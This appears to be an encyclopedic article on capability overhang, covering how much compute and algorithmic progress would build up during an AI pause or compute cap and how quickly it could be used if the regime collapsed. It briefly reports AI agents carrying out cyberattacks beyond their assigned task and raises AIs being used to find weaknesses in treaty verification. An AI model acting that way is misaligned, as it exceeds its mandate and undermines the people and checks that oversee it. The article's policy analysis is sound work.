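# Capability overhang and breakout when a frontier AI consolidation regime collapses

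## Consolidation regimes and the overhang objection

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a capability overhang is the gap between the capability developers have under some restraint and the capability they could quickly reach if the restraint ended. The idea matters for proposals to reduce the dangers of advanced AI by confining development to a single project or stopping it for years under a law or treaty. Critics can accept that restraint gains time and still worry about what happens if it fails. Chip factories may keep running in the meantime, and researchers may keep finding better methods. If a government then defects, someone steals the leading system, or a new administration abandons the treaty, many states and companies might make years of progress in a few months.

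### What it takes to build a frontier model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers run the network over enormous quantities of text and other data, and an automated procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The long first phase of this process is called pretraining. Frontier training is training at or near the scale of the most capable models of the day. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the inner workings of the trained network remain largely opaque, even to its developers.

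Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 63 years, or a thousand chips a little over three weeks. Frontier developers therefore need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few firms can make, which is why most plans for controlling AI start with the chips.

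Algorithms are the methods used to develop a model: the network design, the training recipe and the choice of data. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so a developer with twice the chips and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Algorithms are also much harder to restrict than chips, because they spread through papers and the people who know them.

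Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips, including a thief, can run the model without repeating the training. The file may hold trillions of numbers, but copying it costs almost nothing compared with producing it.

### Forms of consolidation, and the case for it

A consolidation regime is any arrangement that confines frontier AI development to one or very few projects, or halts it by agreement or law.

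One form of consolidation regime permits only a single project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a version in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. The paper credits this "US National Project" with central safeguards and limited proliferation, but still rates the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. Other proposals would have several states share one project, so that none has a reason to race.

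A moratorium, which Barnett and Scher favour, stops frontier work altogether. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the machinery to stop AI development on demand, and later to use it until researchers have good grounds to think that development can resume safely. They rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low under a halt, but concede that a halt is hard to bring about and is not a complete strategy.

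The remaining form is a cap on training size, which forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty for such a cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). A fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that drafters therefore expect to revise their limits. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so. A low enough cap is hard to distinguish from a moratorium, and Miotti and Wasil call theirs a moratorium.

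The case for any of these regimes is that fewer projects make fewer critical attempts. A critical attempt here means building or deploying an AI system so capable that nobody could correct a failure of control afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt carries an independent 5% chance of an uncorrectable failure. The chance of at least one such failure in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real projects share methods, so they would tend to fail or succeed together. The risk from ten attempts would therefore be lower than 40%, but still above 5% unless their outcomes were perfectly correlated.

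Consolidation might also reduce the pressure to race. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, gives an example in which two countries could build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60%. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and it might decide that no advantage is worth that. On these numbers, racing and waiting can both be stable, depending largely on what each side believes about the other. An agreement that both can verify would change those beliefs. Carlsmith adds that some governments may not think the danger is real, in which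 case they would rush whatever the others did.

Another argument is that safety research takes time, and a developer who must ship the next system before understanding the last one will eventually ship something dangerous. People who accept this argument disagree widely about how much time they need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Scher and his colleagues discuss a halt that might last decades. The difference matters because a longer halt gives an overhang more time to build.

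### Plan A and Plan S

Two proposals are detailed enough to test the objection on. The first is *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* as essentially an arms control deal. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Without the deal, AI research would have been fully automated in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed that year. Instead, companies in several countries scale up slowly, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of firms catch up with the frontier. Around 2035, development pauses at AI that matches or beats top human experts and could do nearly all white-collar work. It resumes once researchers are very confident of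 alignment, meaning that they can build AI that pursues the goals its makers intend, and reaches superintelligence in 2040.

Plan A counts as a consolidation regime in the sense used here only because of the stop in 2035, since the plan increases the number of frontier developers. It also keeps vast numbers of expert-level AIs working through the pause, many of them on alignment research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, says the pause may go on indefinitely if that research fails. To hold the deal together, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side remains able to wreck the other's data centres. The plan is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction. In the interview, Kokotajlo says he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

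Plan S is a halt. The label comes from the same group, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses it for the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1's training compute was already about four times the upper limit.

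Most of the treaty deals with how to check compliance. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, the coalition would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would have physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed given earlier, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty's rules harder to verify, because otherwise models would keep improving under the cap.

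Scher and colleagues think no narrower arrangement would last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years under a US–China pact without global enforcement.

Plan A and Plan S would leave different resources available if they failed. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement observes that progress in Plan A comes mostly from additional compute, with algorithmic advances deliberately held back, so data centres keep growing. Plan S holds back both training and algorithms, but the chips that exist when it begins remain.

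### How things stood in December 2026

No consolidation regime exists. Companies' halts in 2026 have been short and self-imposed, and the public debate has mostly been about slowing down rather than stopping.

Amodei set off much of that argument in September with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he called for pacing because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He proposed independent evaluators inside each frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. He did not propose halting training. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needs pacing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that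 President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

A second essay followed on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei asked for a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He repeated his view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

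The effect of these steps is disputed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, though it accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus. It also reports that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates from his group's model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He acknowledges that these model outputs have wide uncertainty. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S.

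In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's stated worry about authoritarian states getting ahead in AI would not apply to such a pause, but the overhang objection still would, because the pause could end.

### Where the objection comes from

The objection took something like its present form in 2023, when open calls to pause AI prompted a series of essays for and against. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a pause. She thought an effective global pause would risk tyranny and a partial one would mostly backfire. Among the harms of an effective global pause, she ranked the added risk of a fast takeoff, a sudden surge in AI capability, second only to tyranny. One of her opponents granted that a surge becomes more likely if governments stop development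 for a while and then remove every limit, but he denied that anyone was proposing this. He wanted a pause that would lead to permanent regulation, so that the limits would never all be lifted at once.

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI paper above) argued further that fear of an overhang may turn a temporary pause into a permanent one. When a pause lifts, he wrote, developers can suddenly use all the compute they have, so capabilities might jump almost overnight, and the longer the pause, the larger the jump. A society that fears this jump may keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly.

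Supporters of restraint have since taken the point seriously. Carlsmith, who argues strongly for restraint, lists overhangs among the ways it could do net harm. He worries that civilisation would have had no chance to adapt to the built-up progress. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for a quick advance followed by a brief pause near the end, and warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

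Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the overhang objection to Plan A itself. By the time of the 2035 pause, the overhang includes expert-level AIs as well as chips and methods. A defector could set millions of these AIs to finding weaknesses in the systems that verify the deal. If the other side took even days to respond, that could be fatal.

Put together from these sources, the objection has five premises.

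1. **Usable inputs build up.** While the regime holds, the world accumulates chips, better algorithms, or the weights of capable models. How much depends on what the regime restricts and for how long.
2. **They convert quickly into capability.** Once free to act, developers can turn the accumulated inputs into much more capable systems in weeks or months. They do not first need years of experiments at the scales the regime forbade.
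3. **Many actors hold them.** The inputs are spread among several governments and companies, or soon would be after a theft, so that no single party could take the next step alone and at its own pace.
4. **The regime ends abruptly.** Its limits lapse all at once, or one party breaks them in secret. Nobody carries out a wind-down, the deliberate and staged lifting of limits.
5. **A sudden jump is worse than the same progress spread out.** The comparison is between two routes to the same level of capability. On the sudden one, people have less chance to test each generation of systems, learn from its failures and prepare for the next.

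The first two premises determine the size of the overhang, the next two describe its release, and only the fifth explains why this is bad. A defender of consolidation can challenge any of them, and existing plans already do. Plan S's ban on algorithmic research targets the first premise. Plan A lets dozens of companies reach the frontier, so the third premise largely holds under it, and the plan depends on keeping the fourth from coming true. If all five premises hold, consolidation has a drawback, which must still be weighed against its benefits of fewer critical attempts and more time.

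## How much effective compute builds up during a pause

The first premise of the overhang objection is that usable inputs accumulate while a regime holds. Few people doubt that some would, but the amount is much harder to estimate, because recorded growth rates come from an industry running at full speed and a pause would change them.

### Four kinds of overhang

Installed chips are the most obvious kind of compute that builds up during a pause. A ban on large training runs leaves existing data centres in place, and their owners can keep using them to run permitted models for customers. If the ban ended, the same machines could go back to training. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) points out that states expecting a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capacity once it took effect.

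Another part of the overhang is the cash or credit that developers would spend on chips as soon as the rules allowed. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* cites figures from the rating agency Moody's showing that in mid-2026 the five largest US cloud companies had about $2.8 trillion of commitments, mostly outside their adjusted debt, including around $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet started. Turning money into compute is slow, though, because buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems in 2027 and 2028, and a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten in parts of Europe. Unspent money would therefore add less compute in the week a regime collapses than it would two years later.

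Untried algorithms are methods that researchers have worked out but nobody has used at scale, because they are either secret or banned by the regime. Plan A would build up a public stock of them. As Forethought describes the plan, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and a consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once. Plan S bans the research itself, so its stock should be smaller, though it would still include any untried algorithms developers already had when the treaty came into force.

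The remaining kind is unused potential in models that already exist. Developers can let a reasoning model run for longer on each problem, which raises its capability without new training. They can also run more copies. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. Chips left idle by a training ban could therefore run a very large number of copies. If a regime restricted training but not use, developers would exploit much of this potential during the pause. It would accumulate mainly if the regime limited use as well.

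These stocks multiply one another. A better training method is more useful to someone with more chips, so overhang estimates usually multiply growth rates together.

### The formula and three illustrative pauses

If *c* is the yearly growth in physical compute, *a* the yearly algorithmic progress and *t* the number of years the pause lasts, then the growth in effective compute over the whole pause is

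accumulated factor = (c × a)^t

If the world's chips double in a year and algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute triples, and after two such years it has grown 9-fold. The table shows the growth over a three-year pause for three illustrative pairs of rates, chosen to show how much the result depends on them.

| Illustrative case | Compute growth a year | Algorithmic progress a year | Combined, a year | After three years |
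|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | about 9-fold |
| Middle | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | about 420-fold |
| Fast | 4 | 6 | 24 | about 14,000-fold |

The fast case is roughly 1,500 times higher than the slow one. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 64 and chip growth for a factor of 23, so algorithms drive more of the spread with these inputs. The length of the pause also matters because it is the exponent. Extending the middle case from three years to five, the length of Plan A's pause, would raise the increase from 420-fold to about 24,000-fold.

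The formula leaves out any gap that exists on the first day. A regime that freezes developers at their current level starts with no gap, but a cap below the current frontier creates an overhang as soon as it takes effect. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), developers trained frontier models in 2025 with 10 to 100 times the compute that Plan S would allow. Under Plan S, the accumulated factor would come on top of a starting gap of at least tenfold, and probably more by now, since training runs have grown since 2025.

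It is also easy to read too much into the result. A 420-fold increase in effective compute does not mean AI that is 420 times as capable, or research that runs 420 times as fast. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which compute quadruples every year, but he assumes that quadrupling the compute devoted to research only doubles its pace. Three years of that growth gives 64 times the compute and 8 times the research capacity. (How much of the stock turns into capability is a separate dispute, over whether progress catches up after a halt.)

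### How fast the chips accumulate

Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, even during a pause. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he works out one consequence. At full speed, the lab in his model spends half its compute on improving its AI. If it waits a year before starting, its compute quadruples, so it can follow the same schedule with an eighth of its compute. It can use the freed compute for safety research or customers, or, if it is less careful, to move faster. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

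As evidence for the doubling time, he cites the compute used to train machine-learning models, which has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Others find similar rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5-fold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses 4.1-fold a year for the budgets of notable models. But these figures all describe training runs, and during a pause the stock of chips grows instead. A developer can make its largest run bigger without buying more chips, by giving it a larger share of the chips it has or running it for longer. Growth in training compute therefore probably overstates growth in the stock.

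Spending gives a more direct view. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, about 2.2 times the $105.8 billion they spent a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Each dollar also buys roughly 1.3 times as much computation as it did a year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, these figures suggest that the firms bought perhaps 2.8 times as much compute as a year earlier, though this is rough because part of the money goes on land, buildings and power equipment. Some suppliers grew much faster for a time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and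 third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

However, the compute available after a pause is the accumulated stock, which can grow at a different rate from yearly purchases. If purchases keep growing by the same factor every year, the stock eventually grows by that factor too. If they hold steady, the stock still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, which relies on satellite images, counted 65 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity operating in the United States in November 2026 and another 58 GW under construction. Completing those buildings would nearly double capacity even if nobody began another one. If builders instead added 10 GW a quarter for three years, capacity would reach 185 GW, growing by an average of about 1.4-fold a year, the same as in the slow case above. Goldman Sachs forecasts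 similar growth, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, with US data centres' power demand rising from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or about 1.5-fold a year. Compute would grow somewhat faster than power, since newer chips do more calculation per watt.

### What the downturn of November 2026 did to chip growth

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how steady this growth is. Data centres were a major issue in the US midterm elections on 3 November, and *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Two days later, technology stocks were falling, which *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) described as a reaction to a premature end of the data-centre boom. They slumped again in the middle of the month, when the technology-heavy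 Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week, even though Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) blames the way the industry pays for its growth. Most of the large US cloud companies now spend more than their operations bring in, so they need to borrow.

Lenders had become wary. By 25 November, the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18%. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported record prices for insurance against defaults by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

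MacCarthy and Klaus dispute that the voters caused the crash. They note that AI stocks were already falling in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If politics caused the crash, a government can slow chip growth by limiting construction. But if the cause was doubt about revenue, a ban on frontier training might slow chip growth without any rule about chips, because investors would no longer expect the profits that better models were supposed to bring.

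Construction changed less. Builders started 8.4 GW of US capacity between July and September, 28% less than in the spring quarter but 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on Cleanview's record. Cancellations were also rising. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates that about $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs expected only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule. Even so, Moody's forecast that the largest US buyers would raise their capital spending from over $800 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027. The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* reported in early December that analysts were still raising their 2027 earnings estimates for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

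The downturn had not stopped the build-up by December, but it had made another doubling like the previous year's look doubtful. On Moody's figures, spending would rise by about a quarter in 2027. This counts against Gan's simplifying assumption that fourfold growth continues unchanged through a pause of several years.

A slump does not by itself remove the overhang. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarcer capacity to push developers from training towards serving customers, but those chips would still be available for training later. Croucher compares the boom with the telecom expansion of the late 1990s, whose networks found a use after many of their builders had gone bankrupt. The chips of a failed data-centre company would likewise pass to someone else. Unlike cables, AI chips become outdated within several years. A long pause with few new purchases would therefore eventually shrink the usable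 stock, but a three-year pause probably would not.

The compute buildup depends heavily on what the regime permits. Under Plan A, governments let data centres expand and companies sell the services of expert-level AI, so demand for chips could stay very high. Under Plan S, only existing models and specialised systems would create demand, so chip purchases might fall considerably. But when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies in mid-2026, none planned to cut their AI budget, which suggests that the models of 2026 could support a lot of hardware even if nobody trained better ones.

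### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is harder to observe than chips, and estimates of it vary far more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that many of the fiercest debates in AI depend on algorithmic progress, including how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months using less training compute.

The most cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the training compute language models needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months. This is a 2.83-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to 3. At that rate, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* illustrates, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, also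 from research published in 2024.

Other approaches give similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year and an estimate of around 3-fold by Gundlach and colleagues, who studied open models (those whose weights anyone can download) and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. The essay notes that these figures agree closely, but then questions what they measure.

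*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* argues that most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from just two changes, both of which help more at larger scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Since training budgets grew about fourfold a year over those years, an improvement whose benefit rises with scale would look like steady yearly progress even if nobody discovered anything new.

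If this is right, the accumulation formula multiplies two numbers that are not independent. Under a cap on training size, part of what researchers call algorithmic progress would stop, because it was a by-product of larger runs. A developer who broke the cap and trained at a much larger scale would then get some of that gain all at once, so the regime would only have delayed it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Epoch AI in December 2025, covers newer models and puts results from many different tests on a single scale of capability. It checks algorithmic progress directly in two ways. The first finds models that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the required compute fell. The second compares models whose training compute is within a factor of about 1.4 of the same level, and measures how much their capability rose.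 The second method gave between 0.1 and 1.6 capability units a year, with a median of about 0.4, a sixteenfold range that is little help in choosing a value of *a*. The paper also warns that careless use of such data could greatly inflate the estimate. If two models released a month apart differed fivefold in compute, assuming that the pace would continue for a year would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

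Studies of catch-up give much higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. For each level of capability, it picks out the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The slopes differ between levels, so the overall figure is somewhere between 16- and 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages them. The paper's own weighting gives 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58-fold.

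In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model would look efficient beside them. A rerun without two of the data points lowered the weighted figure to 1.64 orders of magnitude, or about 44-fold, and the reader accepted that their original claim was wrong. Part of the objection still holds, because one figure cannot measure both how quickly followers match an old result and how quickly the best methods improve.

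The slower rate seems the right one for estimating how far the leading developers could advance when a pause ends. The catch-up rate is relevant to how many others could reach the level at which the frontier stopped, but the observed pace may not last through a pause because followers learn from the leader's continuing advances. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods spreading to it. That figure follows from his assumptions and nobody has measured it, but the mechanism is plausible, and it weakens as the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped.

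### Research under a compute limit

Regimes that limit compute might slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett's 2025 study is the first attempt to check how many chips they need. He read the technical reports for two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for their predecessors, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the researchers' hardware capacity, meaning how many operations a second their chips could perform.

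Many important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips of the time. A single H100, at the speed given earlier, could do the same work in about 22 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require a complete training run. Some of those nine still needed many chips. For example, testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

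Barnett also found that capping total operations at what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. On this evidence, the 16 H100s that Plan S leaves unmonitored would have been enough for at least half of the innovations, which supports the treaty's separate ban on research.

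However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total operations rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would be far looser than the ones that ruled out half of the older innovations.

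The study has biases in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that an idea still helps at a larger scale, so each innovation took more compute than Barnett's figure suggests. But the researchers were not trying to save compute. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas earlier, and they might turn to improvements that need few chips. Critics of compute limits worry that labs that cannot grow might look harder for efficient methods, some of which would also work at large scale once the limits ended. It is unclear whether labs are neglecting such methods today, since they already have strong commercial reasons to look for them.

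A more serious limitation is that the study counts innovations without weighting them by their contribution, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. If most of the historical gain came from the transformer and from better-balanced training, the important question is whether researchers could have found those two under a compute cap. They could easily have developed the transformer under the cap, but its full value only became apparent when developers built much larger models. During a pause, researchers could therefore accumulate many ideas that need little compute to develop but that nobody can rank by value. Even the people who held this algorithmic overhang would be uncertain of its size.

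People are the other input to research. A ban would remove most of the funding and jobs, and many researchers would presumably move to other work. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret programme. He also lists ways this constraint could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, restricting human researchers would achieve much less. That possibility is no longer remote, and it matters most for Plan A, which has expert-level AIs.

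Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments can confiscate or destroy chips, but they can't make people forget a published method.

### Three years with sourced figures

The next table applies the same formula with rates from the evidence above. The 1.4 is the growth in US data-centre capacity if building levels off at 10 GW a quarter, and the 2.8 assumes that spending keeps more than doubling.

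| Compute growth a year | Algorithmic progress a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new chips) | 3 (historical) | 27-fold |
| 1.4 (building levels off) | 3 (historical) | about 74-fold |
| 2.8 (spending keeps doubling) | 3 (historical) | about 590-fold |
| 4 (Gan's scenario) | 3 (historical) | about 1,700-fold |
| 5 (trend in the largest training runs) | 2 to 6 | 1,000- to 27,000-fold |
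| 1.4 (building levels off) | 16 to 60 (catch-up) | about 11,000- to 590,000-fold |

With these inputs, it is less clear that algorithms account for most of the spread in results. Raising chip growth from 1.4x to 5x a year multiplies the three-year result by about 46, while raising algorithmic progress from 2x to 6x a year multiplies it by 27. Algorithms dominate only under the catch-up estimates, which apply to followers. For leading developers, a result in the thousands generally requires chips to accumulate as if there were no pause. If a regime stops large training runs but leaves chip production and research legal, a result between a few tens and a few hundreds seems more likely. This range is a judgement from weak evidence, and faster research by AI systems could push the figure well above it.

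Less effective compute would build up under a regime that also restricted chips and research. Suppose that under Plan S the stock of chips stopped growing and secret or accidental progress improved algorithms by 20% a year, an illustrative figure. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 1.7 over three years. The gap between the treaty's cap and the 2025 frontier was already 10- to 100-fold, so nearly all of the overhang would have existed when the treaty took effect.

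Plan A lies towards the other end, because it adds data centres by design and lasts much longer. Forethought estimates that the compute built up under the plan would make an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI) 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take a couple of weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. These estimates don't include any further speedup from the banned algorithms.

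## Whether progress catches up after a halt

A large stock of unused chips and methods is dangerous only if developers can turn it into capability quickly. The second premise of the overhang objection is that they can do so within weeks or months, without first spending years on the experiments the regime forbade.

### Two models of resumption

*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts, describes two simplified models of what happens when a leading lab stops making its training runs bigger and later starts again. In the catch-up model, progress has an underlying curve, and the lab returns to that curve once it is free to do so. In the delay model, the lab resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves it permanently three years behind where it would have been.

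Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year and stands at 100 when a three-year halt begins. Under the catch-up model, it rises quickly to about 130 soon after the halt ends. Under the delay model, it resumes rising by 10 points a year and reaches 130 three years after the halt ends.

Stein-Perlman thinks progress would partly catch up after a halt, but he does not know by how much. He adds that the extent of catch-up also determines whether a leading lab that pauses alone gives up its lead. Critics' objections that a pause risks a sudden jump in capabilities and that the leader would lose ground can therefore both be partly right, but not both fully right. If progress catches up fully, a jump is possible but the leader loses little in the long run, whereas if it does not catch up at all, the leader loses ground permanently but there is no jump.

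He suggests a thought experiment for choosing between the models. Suppose someone had trained an AI system in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If that system would have been only slightly weaker than GPT-4, developers in 2018 mainly lacked compute, and a lab with a large stock of chips could leap ahead. If it would have been far weaker, much of GPT-4's quality came from what developers learned in between.

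### What developers lose during a halt

Developers learn from each training run how to do the next one. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. A past mistake gives a rough idea of how much compute a lab might waste by skipping steps. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. They had tested it on small models, and it allotted too little compute to data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the old rule wasted little compute at the scales where Kaplan's team had tested it and more at larger ones, although the waste stayed below tenfold across much of the range that developers use today.

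A developer who went straight from the cap to a run hundreds of times larger could easily make errors of this kind. But if the stock had grown 420-fold, as in the middle case of the previous section, wasting nine tenths of it would still leave a 42-fold increase. The developer could also do the intermediate runs first. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes less than six hours, one of 10^25 a little over two days, and one of 10^26 about 23 days. Understanding the results would take longer, but the developer might regain the lost experience in months rather than years.

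People and money may be harder to get back. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues that new technologies depend on the expectation of future profits, which even a temporary ban can destroy. Investors move their money elsewhere. Students who expect a ban to last more than a few years choose another field, and people already in the field think about leaving. He expects venture capital to return fairly quickly after a ban, but skilled people to return more slowly.

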